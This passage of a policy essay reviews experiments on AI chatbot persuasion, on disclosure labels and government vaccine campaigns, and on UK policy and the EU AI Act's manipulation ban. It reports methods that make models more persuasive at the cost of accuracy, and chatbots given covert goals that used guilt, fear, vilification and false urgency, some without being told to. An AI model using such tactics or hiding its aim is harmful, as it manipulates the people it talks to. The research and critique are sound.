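For the post-training, the researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict how far each possible reply would shift the listener's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least a dozen replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. The method added only 0.63 points on average to commercial models that their developers had already trained heavily. Training a model to copy the most successful past conversations added nothing measurable.

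A ministry or a covert operator could therefore build a highly persuasive system without buying the biggest model. Records of which replies changed people's minds are harder to get. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that employs several of the researchers, does not let them share such transcripts from their later work, partly because others could use the transcripts to train persuasive models.

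*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with members of the public, professional fundraisers and champion debaters, who could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. Relative to a neutral chat, the public moved strangers by 4.7 points, the fundraisers by 6.9, the debaters by 8.3 and the AI by about 13. None of the 275 people whom the researchers assessed individually did better than the AI, even after some of the debaters had practised against it.

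The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write at human length and speed. Without those limits, it sent nearly 300 words in under a second, while a debater sent 54 words in a minute and a half. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 when slowed down. At least on policy questions, much of what AI adds to persuasion seems to come from the number of arguments it makes.

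### The cost in accuracy

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used a web-searching model to check 466,769 claims made by the models, and compared its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. Of these claims, 81 per cent were more accurate than not. But the methods that made the models more persuasive mostly made them less accurate too. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 per cent to 62 per cent. The newer version was more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Larger models were more accurate than small ones, but only among those the researchers had trained in the same way.

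The researchers then estimated that if a developer combined the most persuasive settings, the effect would rise to 15.9 points, and to 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. Such a chatbot made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30 per cent, or six or seven, were inaccurate. The average setup made fewer than 6 claims, of which 16 per cent, or about one, were inaccurate.

The falsehoods don't seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more inaccurate claims but didn't persuade people any better. David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News that lies are not more compelling than the truth (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). The models probably made false claims because, when pushed to produce more facts, they ran out of accurate ones.

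A chatbot that a health ministry trains to raise uptake can make errors that no official wanted, and users may not notice them. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether listeners felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

### Candidates, policies and campaign adverts

People are harder to move on candidates than on policies. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin and colleagues randomly matched Americans with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (reviewed in Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025). Participants gave their voting intentions, then exchanged three rounds of messages with the chatbot, which had instructions to stay polite, use facts and fit its arguments to the person's stated preferences. The 2,306 US participants knew the AI would try to persuade them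 (Nature Asia, *Chatbots may influence voting intentions*, 2025).

The chatbots shifted support by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, mostly among people who had opposed the candidate. About a third of the effect remained a month later. Talking about policy worked better than talking about personality. The chatbots had similar effects before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and in all three countries those backing right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. In a companion experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift was more than 10 points. Most voters had probably settled their view of Trump years before, while few had thought much about psychedelics. A government explaining an unfamiliar policy is also addressing people who have thought little about the subject.

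Vargiu and Nai put the effect of ordinary political advertising on vote choice at less than one point, but they compare a chatbot in a survey with adverts in real life. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* makes a fairer comparison in two experiments with 19,145 Americans. In August 2025, participants watched an unrelated video, watched a campaign advert of 30 to 60 seconds, or talked to one of four chatbots about whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower in-state rate for college tuition. The advert raised support for the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3.

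The rest of the comparison is weaker. On the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the advert with a blank page, so the researchers adjusted a figure from an earlier study to estimate the advert's effect at 5.9 points, against 13.6 for the chatbots. The second experiment, in November 2025, tested newer models but had no advert. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive in both experiments, and xAI's Grok was generally the least. The study measured opinions only straight after the conversation, and people spent longer with the chatbots than with the one-minute advert.

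It also suggests that no single approach to persuasion works in every case. Telling the chatbots to use facts and evidence, which worked so well in Britain, made no overall difference here. It helped Claude and Grok but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Shifts were larger in conversations where the chatbot urged people to do something, such as call their representative, though that tactic wasn't assigned at random.

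The older study, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), found that two earlier Claude models were about as persuasive as a three-minute video and, in a second test, short campaign adverts. Better models probably explain much of the change since then.

The advert's result is a reason to be cautious about all these figures. The advert moved 13.5 per cent of people in a survey, but advertising of this kind shifts actual votes by less than one percentage point. Supporting a tuition policy isn't the same as choosing a president, but much of the gap probably exists because everyone in the survey was shown the advert and nobody heard from the other side.

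### What tailoring adds

Personal data added less to persuasion than anything else tested in the 2025 British experiments. The researchers gave the model a person's initial rating and written reasons, trained models on data that also included facts such as age, gender and party, and used all of this to pick the best reply. None of these three methods added more than a point.

Other studies report larger effects. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a consensus that personalisation is decisive. Its evidence is an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which personalisation raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2 per cent. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) compares the same experiment with large studies that found personalisation added little to a strong generic message. It describes the experiment as a contest in which GPT-4, given facts about its opponent,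 beat human debaters. If that description is right, the 81.2 per cent combines the advantage of being an AI with the advantage of having personal data.

The 81.2 per cent figure also sounds bigger than it is because it refers to odds. If 50 in every 100 people would otherwise have moved towards the speaker, 81.2 per cent higher odds mean that 64 do. That is still a large effect, but the figure is not directly comparable with 0.43 points.

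Another reason for the small gains from personal tailoring is probably that people reveal their worries as they talk to a chatbot, so a profile collected in advance adds little information.

Tailoring can also backfire. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested donation appeals and found that messages tailored to the recipient raised more money than generic ones in one of two studies, while messages tailored to the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones in both. If the right profile gains a ministry 1 point over a plain message and the wrong one loses it 2, the ministry has to guess correctly more than two-thirds of the time to come out ahead. WHO's monitoring system, which only had to recognise the topic of a post, barely reached that accuracy in English and fell well short of it in Spanish.

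If persuasion is judged by its purpose, these results weaken the case for the profiled vaccine messages. But the results come from data that people volunteered to researchers, whereas a state knows who has just lost a parent or fallen behind with the rent. It is not yet clear how much more persuasive messages would be if they drew on those facts.

### Vaccine trials

The closest evidence on the ministry's chatbot comes from trials on vaccination against HPV, a virus that causes most cervical cancers. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain whose children, as far as they knew, had not had the vaccine. On average, the parents rated their chance of getting the child vaccinated within a year at 27 out of 100.

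The researchers randomly assigned the parents to four groups. One received nothing, and another spent at least three minutes reading their own government's HPV leaflet. The other two spent at least three minutes chatting with GPT-4o, which wrote in its usual style for one group and kept to a few sentences at a time for the other. Both chatbots had information on each parent's main reason for not vaccinating, so they could address it directly.

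Immediately afterwards, the leaflets had raised parents' intentions by 0.53 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary), the usual chatbot by 0.48 and the brief one by 0.33. After 45 days, only the leaflets' effect was still detectable, at 0.17. No method increased the number of parents who reported that their child had been vaccinated, but booking an appointment takes time and the trial was smaller than planned, so it could have missed a modest effect on vaccination. The chatbots knew each parent's objection, yet they had no visible advantage over a leaflet of about 600 words that was the same for everyone in the country.

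A trial in China had a more favourable result. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) randomised 180 school classes, covering 2,671 parents of girls aged about 12 to 15. Parents in half the classes had two weeks' access to a chatbot that drew its answers from a database of official health information. In that group, 7.1 per cent of parents had their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment, against 1.8 per cent in the other classes. Most of these parents had only booked. In those two weeks, 17 girls in the chatbot group and one in the comparison group were vaccinated.

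The two trials made different comparisons. The Chinese comparison group got no leaflet, only the usual local promotion, while coordinators sent the chatbot group a link every four days. The reminders alone may have prompted some bookings. Sehgal and colleagues set the same minimum time for their leaflet and chatbot groups, and they discuss a US trial in which a chatbot beat an official brochure but also held parents' attention for much longer. A ministry deciding what to buy needs to know whether a chatbot beats the leaflet it already has, and so far only the trial with equal minimum time provides direct evidence on that.

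Access to a chatbot in China did not make parents more willing to vaccinate. Willingness started above 70 per cent and fell slightly among parents with and without access. But 49 per cent of parents with access talked to a health professional, compared with 18 per cent of those without. The chatbot seems mainly to have helped parents act on a willingness they already had.

Research on petitions supports this. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the next. But the chatbot versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Arguing from facts was the best way to change opinions but the least effective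 of eight ways to get signatures. Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while most of the extra signatures came from existing supporters.

A ministry could therefore misjudge its chatbot by asking people what they think of vaccines. Signing a petition is also much easier than taking a child to a clinic.

### From a survey to ten million people

After counting the cost of getting people's attention, Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter and ordinary campaign methods cost $100. They still concluded that the ordinary methods were much easier to expand, because it's hard to get millions of people to talk to a chatbot.

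In a hypothetical campaign, a ministry offers a vaccine chatbot to 10 million people, and 2 per cent of them, or 200,000, use it. The conversation persuades 5 in every 100 users to have the vaccine, which changes 10,000 decisions. The ministry also runs an advert that 8 million people see, which changes 1 decision in every 1,000, or 8,000. The chatbot is fifty times as effective per user as the advert is per viewer, yet it changes only 2,000 more decisions. If fewer than 1.6 per cent of those offered the chatbot used it, the advert would change more.

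| Campaign | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Advert seen by 8 million, 0.1-point effect | 8,000 |
| Chatbot offered to 10 million, 2% use it, 5-point effect | 10,000 |
| The chatbot, with tailoring that adds 0.43 points | 10,860 |
| The chatbot, once 60% of its effect has faded | 4,000 |
| The chatbot, if three in four users had already decided to have the vaccine | 2,500 |
| The chatbot, inside a service that 30% of people use | 150,000 |

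Tailoring adds 860 people. The ministry would gain as many by raising usage from 2 to about 2.2 per cent, perhaps with a clearer link on its website.

Fading reduces the effect further. The table assumes that 40 per cent of the effect survives, close to what the British experiments found after a month, but the loss grows with time. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again in September 2026, typically ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human persuaders from 7.3 to almost nothing. The advert's effect would fade too. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the chatbot and the video each kept a little over half of their effect after five weeks, so fading would not have changed which had the larger effect. In the HPV trial it did, because the leaflets' effect lasted longer. Fading matters less for a single jab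 than for an election, since a person who has the vaccine next week can't undo the decision when the argument wears off.

Self-selection is harder to allow for. People who open a health ministry's chatbot are likely to trust the ministry already, and those who distrust it most will probably stay away. If three in four users had already decided to have the vaccine, only 50,000 people could be persuaded, and a 5-point effect would change the minds of 2,500 of them. Even paid volunteers drop out. In the HPV trial, 72 of the 648 parents assigned to a chatbot began the survey but left without giving their intentions, compared with 9 of the 325 assigned to a leaflet. However, the effect could be larger among the few doubters who use the chatbot, because they came with questions. And if the ministry mainly wants bookings, willing users who keep putting off the appointment are the people most worth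 reaching.

The last row shows how governments differ from political campaigns, which have to pay for attention. People have to visit official websites to renew a passport or claim a benefit, so a government could show them a persuasive chatbot at almost no extra cost. At 30 per cent usage, the same modest effect changes 150,000 decisions. The true figure would be lower, because most people who came to renew a passport would be less attentive than a paid volunteer. But reach affects the total far more than tailoring does, and a state can sometimes make exposure compulsory.

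### What nobody has measured

No published experiment appears to have tested a real government campaign in which AI persuades people who never signed up for a study. The Chinese trial comes closest, since it recruited parents through schools and measured real appointments, but researchers built the chatbot and every parent had agreed to take part. No one has measured the effect of covert operations either.

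The experiments leave several gaps that matter especially for governments. They used strangers or unnamed chatbots, so they can't show whether an official name would make a chatbot more or less persuasive. Most measured one conversation, while a ministry could talk to the same person every month for years. Repetition might sustain the effect or only annoy people. Hackenburg and colleagues list compliance with public health policy among the higher-stakes outcomes still to test. The studies also didn't measure whether people trust the health service less after learning that its chatbot was built to persuade them.

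A ministry could answer some of this by offering its chatbot to a randomly chosen half of the population and comparing vaccination records for everyone in both halves, including those who ignored the offer. In the invented campaign, the chatbot changes 10,000 decisions among 10 million people, which is 0.1 per cent. If 60 per cent of people would have the vaccine anyway, researchers would need nearly four million people in each group to detect that difference reliably. Few organisations apart from states and the largest platforms have lists of that many people, so outsiders could not easily run the test themselves if the ministry chose not to. Nor could they easily check the ministry's result if it kept the records private.

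## Whether AI persuasion informs people, and whether disclosure protects them

A chatbot that shifts someone's opinion by ten points may have taught them something or worn them down, and the size of the shift doesn't show which. The difference matters most to people who think manipulation consists of getting around someone's reasoning. People who think the wrong lies in concealment will ask instead whether users respond differently once they know what is going on. Researchers now have some evidence on both questions.

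### What people learn from chatbots

Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, surveyed 2,499 UK adults just after the July 2024 general election. About a third of chatbot users, or up to 13 per cent of eligible voters, had used a chatbot to find information relevant to their vote.

The researchers then ran trials with 2,858 people. In the first trial, each person rated how much they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They researched two of these subjects, chosen at random, with either a chatbot or a search engine, and then rated the statements again. Research made people believe the true statements more and the false ones less, by almost the same amount with either tool. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes and search users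 about 20.

In another trial, the researchers told GPT-4o to argue for a randomly chosen side or to agree with whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction detectably changed what people learned. Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* reports similar results from two US experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety, in which ChatGPT users learned more than people with no help and about as much as people who used Google.

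These results are reassuring for anyone who fears that persuasive chatbots bypass reasoning, but they are hard to reconcile with the British persuasion experiments, in which the instructions that made models more persuasive mostly made them less accurate. The difference may come from the tasks. Luettgau and colleagues gave people something to find out and let them ask what they liked, while in the persuasion experiments the chatbot led the conversation.

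A knowledge test also can't detect every fault in a conversation. A chatbot that gave a teenager nine true facts in favour of a vaccine would raise her score, even if it never mentioned the side effect. On the concealment view, a gain in knowledge doesn't rule out manipulation, because a speaker who hides his purpose can still teach people something.

The trials covered four subjects in one country and left out models known for strong political bias. Most of the researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute, and one works at Anthropic, whose Claude was among the models they tested.

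### A comparison with citizens who deliberate

Most policy disputes have no correct answer to measure against, so Hewitt and colleagues compared chatbots with four deliberative polls. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran the polls between 2019 and 2023 on taxes and benefits, climate and energy, voting rules, and how chatbots should behave. For each proposal, the researchers compared how average support changed during the poll with how it changed after a chat, which lasted about ten minutes on average.

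The chats moved opinion in broadly the same direction as the polls. The policy discussion seems to have caused this, since a comparison group that talked to a chatbot about travel showed no such pattern. The six models, which included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, had very similar effects on opinion, though users rated them quite differently for accuracy and enjoyment.

The chats did not narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans, which the polls had cut by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that flattery may be the reason, since a chatbot may be more likely than a stranger with opposing views to tell users what they want to hear. If they are right, a chatbot could move average opinion in a well-informed direction while its flattery kept each user from reconsidering, which would be objectionable on the reasoning view.

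The method is also of limited use for judging a single campaign. A model could match the polls on most of the 65 proposals and still push people the wrong way on the one a ministry cares about. The method also requires everyone to accept the polls as a fair standard, although experts choose the briefing papers that participants read. Polls go out of date, and the researchers left out immigration because the facts had changed too much. A chatbot that informed people better than a poll did would get a worse score.

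The result is encouraging for the reasoning view but has little bearing on concealment, because these models had no hidden aim.

### Counting manipulative tactics

Akbulut and colleagues looked directly for tactics that get around reasoning. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, one of Google's own models, and counted eight tactics in its replies:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- vilifying other groups
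- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

Another language model did the counting, and only in the conversations about public policy, where the researchers had checked its judgements against human ones.

The studies took place in the UK, the United States and India. People discussed a policy, divided money between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two food supplements. The funds and supplements were fictional. The researchers recorded people's opinions and also their actions, such as signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus payment.

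The version told to manipulate used at least one of the tactics in 30.3 per cent of its replies, compared with 8.8 per cent for the version that had a covert goal but was told not to deceive. More manipulation sometimes meant more influence, but not reliably. On policy, both versions changed more minds and won more petition signatures than the information cards, with no significant difference between the two. On finance, the manipulative version did better on only one of four measures, strengthening a preference people already had. On health, it had a clearer advantage, reversing more people's preferences than the other version or the cards did.

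People were less likely to be persuaded in conversations where the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely where it vilified a group or raised doubts about their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the chatbot may have turned to guilt when it was already failing to persuade. The results from India differed from the British and American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, so an Indian ministry could not rely on a test done in Britain.

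These findings count against the idea that AI persuades mainly because it manipulates. They don't refute the reasoning view, on which a guilt trip that fails is still an attempt to get around someone's judgement. If anything, they strengthen its case against a ministry that uses such tactics, since on policy the chatbot did about as well without being told to use them. The 8.8 per cent should worry officials more, because the model used some of these tactics when it was only given a goal. Counting the tactics doesn't show whether each appeal to fear suited the danger, which is the test Noggle proposes. The study also couldn't show what being open about the goal would have changed, because both versions of the chatbot hid it.

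### Telling people that a machine is speaking

Saying that AI wrote a message is the easiest disclosure to make, but it seems to make little difference to how persuasive written arguments are. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The messages moved support by 9.74 points on average, with no significant difference between the groups, although 92 per cent of the people who were given an author believed the label. The word "expert" may have made the AI-labelled messages more persuasive, and the experiment could have missed a difference of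 less than about 3 points.

Labels sometimes change what people think of a text. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested a note saying that ChatGPT had written an article on universal basic income. The note, placed at the foot of the article, reduced readers' confidence in the article's accuracy but had limited effects beyond that.

The evidence on health and science is more mixed. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes work by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments made up for part of the loss. It also describes a study by Ballot and colleagues in which talking to a language model reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories, especially when people thought they were talking to a human. ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels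 Reduce Trust in True Science Posts* reports an experiment by Teng Lin in which AI labels misled people, lowering trust in true posts and raising it in false ones.

Labels work better on pictures than on written arguments. In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels reduced belief in what AI-made images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This is probably because a photograph is evidence of an event only if a camera took it, whereas an argument about student-athletes is equally good whoever wrote it. If so, a label would also have mattered on the Reddit comments, which relied on invented personal experience. On the concealment view, then, hiding AI authorship does the most harm when the message relies on testimony. The lack of an effect on plain arguments fits the reasoning view, since readers who are weighing the content have little reason to care who wrote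 it.

### Telling people what the machine wants

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment that separated telling people they are talking to an AI from telling them its aim. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The survey presented every conversation as outreach from "a campaign promoting this policy". Some people first saw a card saying they were about to talk to an AI. Others saw a card that also gave the position the chatbot would argue for, its method, and its instruction to hide that it was trying to persuade them.

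| Group | Source | AI | Aim | Average shift (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No card | Unnamed campaign | Not disclosed | Hinted at | 12.6 |
| AI card | Unnamed campaign | Disclosed | Hinted at | 13.1 |
| Fuller card | Unnamed campaign | Disclosed | Disclosed, with instructions | 6.3 |

People learned almost nothing new from the AI card, since at least 98 per cent of every group realised they had been talking to a chatbot. The fuller card halved the effect, even though everyone already had a hint of the aim. People who saw it reported arguing back more in their heads and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they were not noticeably angrier.

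The fuller card disclosed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. People may be more alarmed to learn that the chatbot was instructed to hide its purpose than to learn the purpose itself. A ministry that simply wrote "this assistant is here to encourage vaccination" would have no such instruction to disclose.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a plainer notice in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Their general warning said language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, may emphasise one side, and can be prompted to persuade or manipulate. In the second experiment, some people also read a specific warning that the AI had instructions to make them agree, or disagree, with the question they were about to discuss.

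Across both experiments, the warnings cut the change in people's opinions by 48 per cent, and the general warning alone cut it by 46 per cent. The second experiment compared the general warning directly with a specific one. The general warning reduced the change by 3.2 points and the specific one by 3.5, a difference too small to show that either worked better. Both estimates are imprecise, and the general warning's true effect in that experiment could have been close to zero. The warnings did not significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI as a whole.

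The two studies suggest that people already know they are talking to a machine but don't keep in mind that it may be taking a side. This is the best experimental support for the concealment view, at least in the broad version that covers hidden aims, because about half of the influence depended on people not thinking about the aim. The other half remained despite the notice, as Susser and colleagues had argued when they said a bare notice would not neutralise manipulation.

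But the half of the persuasive effect that was lost was not necessarily manipulation. Someone who learns that a speaker wants something may discount good arguments along with bad ones. The experiments measured whether warned people were persuaded less, not whether their opinions ended up better founded. Orchinik and Rand call for ways to make people more discerning, not just more sceptical, and for tests on persuasion that serves good ends.

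The half of the persuasive effect that remains after disclosure is harder to judge on the reasoning view. It may come from sound arguments that people accepted knowing the aim behind them, or from one-sided facts, which a notice about the aim doesn't correct. A teenager who reads that the ministry's chatbot favours vaccination still doesn't learn about the side effect it omits, though she now has a reason to ask.

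Disclosing the aim could also change which tool a ministry should choose. In the imagined campaign, the chatbot changed 10,000 decisions and the advert 8,000. If a notice halved the chatbot's effect, the chatbot would change only 5,000. The advert would probably lose little, because people already know that adverts aren't neutral advice. This assumes that vaccine decisions respond to warnings as political opinions do, which these experiments didn't test.

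### Nudges and hidden methods

Disclosure seems to weaken nudges much less. Researchers test this by telling some people about the nudge and comparing them with people who don't know. In one laboratory experiment, *Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?*, a default amount raised contributions to cutting carbon emissions, and the researchers told some participants about the default's possible influence, its purpose or both. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 117 results from 23 publications of this kind. Transparent nudges changed behaviour more than covert ones, but transparency made no difference on measures other than behaviour.

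Knowing about a default doesn't make it any easier to change. This helps the concealment view, because officials can disclose such nudges with little or no loss of effect and so can't claim that secrecy is necessary. It doesn't answer Hausman and Welch's worry about people's control over their own choices, since a disclosed default may hold because people agree with it or because they still can't be bothered to change it.

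People's opinion of a persuader can also change while its influence stays the same. In *Sensed but Not Told*, a chatbot secretly adapted to users' bodily signals, and researchers told users about the sensing halfway through the session. Ratings of the chatbot's persuasiveness then dropped sharply, with no matching change in how far people's attitudes moved. Because the disclosure always came at the midpoint, something else about the later part of the session could have caused the drop. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on surveys about how people feel when judging messages tailored from a personal profile.

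### When the speaker is a government

Few of these experiments name a government as the speaker, but one that tests AI disclosure does. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues showed 1,500 Americans four real social media posts by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, on topics such as melanoma and hearing loss. Some participants saw a label saying that AI had generated or edited the posts, although as far as the researchers knew, people had made all of them.

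The label lowered the posts' credibility by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, and people who saw it learned less. The researchers estimated that it cut the odds of answering a question correctly by 17 per cent. If 79 per cent of answers would otherwise be right, that means about 76 per cent are. Changing "generated" to "edited" on the label didn't help.

Another group saw the posts without a label and then read that, according to news reports, the CDC had been using AI and had chosen not to disclose it. They rated the agency's trustworthiness half a point lower than people who had seen a label from the start. Labelling satisfies the concealment view, but it left people slightly worse informed, which should trouble anyone who cares mainly about reasoning. The experiment also gives a cynical official a reason not to disclose AI use, because people who saw no label generally didn't suspect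 AI, and trust suffered only when they learned it had been concealed.

The tests of source disclosure involve foreign states. Nassetta and Gross (2020), in *State media warning labels can counteract the effects of foreign disinformation*, found that YouTube's notice that the Russian channel RT is state-funded could reduce the effect of RT's election misinformation, but only when the notice was too prominent to miss. The Jerusalem Post's *Labeling Facebook accounts as state media results in reduced engagement* reports that people believed and shared Russian and Chinese posts less if they noticed the label. In a second experiment, with nearly 2,000 Americans, a label naming Canadian state media made people respond more favourably.

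So a source label leads people to judge a message by their opinion of the state behind it. On the concealment view, they are entitled to do this. The effect is less welcome on the reasoning view, because a label could make a false claim from a well-liked government more persuasive.

Disclosing a chatbot's aim had the largest effect on persuasion, but none of these experiments tested it with a named government, where the effect could be smaller or larger. People may already assume that a health ministry wants them vaccinated, in which case they would learn little from a notice. But if they expect neutral information from an official service, learning that its chatbot has a goal could reduce the ministry's persuasiveness more than it reduced an unnamed campaign's.

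## Which safeguards bind governments

Governments that persuade with AI are subject to internal policies, laws, and the terms of the companies whose models they use. The hardest test of each safeguard is whether the government could remove it. For example, a notice that halves a chatbot's influence protects nobody if the ministry can leave it off. A head of communications could remove some safeguards, others would take an act of parliament to remove, and some could not be removed by any government acting alone.

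### The UK's policy on generative AI

Government Communications' *Generative AI policy*, last updated in August 2025, binds the UK's government communicators and their suppliers. They may not create content that misleads, and they need a person's written consent before copying that person's likeness with AI. They must tell people when they are dealing with an AI service, and explain how the service may log and use their conversations. They may not send AI-generated communications to the public without human oversight.

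The vaccine chatbot in the hypothetical campaign would satisfy these disclosure rules because it discloses that it is an AI, and the rule about purposes covers how the user's data is used, not what the chatbot is designed to persuade the user to do.

The weakest clause covers every other use of generative AI. Communicators promise to consider such uses carefully and declare them "when doing so supports the key messages of a campaign". In a vaccine campaign, the key message is that people should get the vaccine. Read literally, the clause commits officials to mentioning AI when that makes the message more convincing, and lets them stay silent when a label would make it less credible, as it did for the CDC's posts. The clause therefore doesn't make officials reveal what they would prefer to hide, which is mostly what makes disclosure rules useful.

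Human oversight also varies by format. For a poster or a press release, it covers production and review, so a communicator sees the final text. For chatbots and services that generate adverts automatically, it covers design, testing and evaluation before launch. A system that rewrites its adverts every week could therefore comply even if no official had read the current ones. Officials couldn't approve every chatbot reply, but they could read a random sample each week, which the policy doesn't require.

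Enforcement is internal. Government Communications makes directors and heads of communications accountable for their organisation's compliance with the civil service's communication standard, and the same people run the campaigns. Parliament can ask questions, but ministers may answer by citing the government's own policy. Asked how the Cabinet Office made sure that AI-driven communications were accurate, the minister, Nick Thomas-Symonds, cited a digital safety framework and official guidance, including the generative AI policy (Parallel Parliament, *Information Services*, 2026).

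As of March 2026, the UK had no legal requirement to label AI-generated content, according to RPC's *UK government publishes research briefing into labelling of GenAI content* (2026). Reuters reported that month that the government planned to consider introducing one (*UK to examine labelling AI content among wider copyright reforms*, 2026).

The government can change these rules by editing a web page, and it has already made a small edit without announcing it there. In December 2025 the policy included an instruction for communicators to follow the Government Publicity Conventions, which are meant to keep official publicity from serving a political party. By July 2026 Government Communications had removed both references to the conventions and, in one place, cited its own "guiding principles" instead. The page still showed August 2025 as its last update and listed the same changes as before,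 although the policy includes a promise to publish a log. The new principles may contain the same rules, so the edit may be harmless, but a reader relying on the page's list of updates would not know about it.

### Records of the tools

UK public bodies also publish descriptions of their algorithmic tools in a common format, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The Cabinet Office record for Assist, the drafting tool for government communicators, names four suppliers, lists the documents in the tool's library, gives the date of its data protection assessment and links to its source code.

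The record covers the tool but not the campaigns that use it. Someone who gets a leaflet can't learn from the record whether Assist drafted the text, who received a different version, or whether an official checked the facts. The entry for "Appeals and review" is "Not applicable", which is reasonable for a tool that makes no decisions about individuals but gives the leaflet's reader nowhere to complain.

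A government panel also assessed Assist in April 2025, before the tool left its trial stage. According to the panel's report, *Government Communications Service Assist (formerly called GCS Co-Pilot)*, the tool passed all 14 points of the government's Service Standard, which include ease of use, privacy and reliability. None of the points concerns how the messages affect readers. The panel came closest to addressing this when it suggested a permanent content designer, who could judge the quality of what Assist writes.

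These documents are useful to journalists and researchers, but departments write their own records and the assessors work within government. A ministry could hide a persuasive aim by describing its chatbot, accurately, as a health information service.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

EU law is harder for a government to remove, because member states can change it only together and with the European Parliament. They last did so in July 2026, when they amended the AI Act. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments delayed some duties and added two bans on AI that produces sexual images of children or of people without their consent. The amendments kept the existing ban on manipulation.

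That ban is in Article 5 of the Act and has applied since February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) set out four conditions, all of which a case has to meet:

1. Somebody sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
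3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. The result causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission explains that the ban can apply even when nobody intends the manipulation, for instance when a system learns manipulative techniques from its training data or because human feedback rewards them. This matters for a ministry that rewards its chatbot for raising vaccine uptake without checking how it does so. The ban covers public authorities as well as companies, and a ministry that builds and runs its own chatbot would have the duties of both a supplier and a user.

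Most government persuasion falls outside the ban because of the fourth condition. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. It isn't banned because quitting causes only temporary discomfort, which the long-term health benefits outweigh. So Article 5 would not stop a health ministry from influencing smokers in ways they can't perceive. The guidelines describe persuasion as open about the system's objectives and helpful to people who want to evaluate what they hear. A vaccine chatbot with a hidden aim doesn't fit that description, but it isn't banned either.

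The AI accounts that pose as neighbours probably fall outside the EU's ban on manipulation as well, though almost nobody would defend them. They are plainly deceptive, but it is hard to find a significant harm if the vaccine is safe and effective. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says the guidelines recognise financial, physical and psychological harm. Losing trust in health advice, or in one's neighbours, is not obviously any of these.

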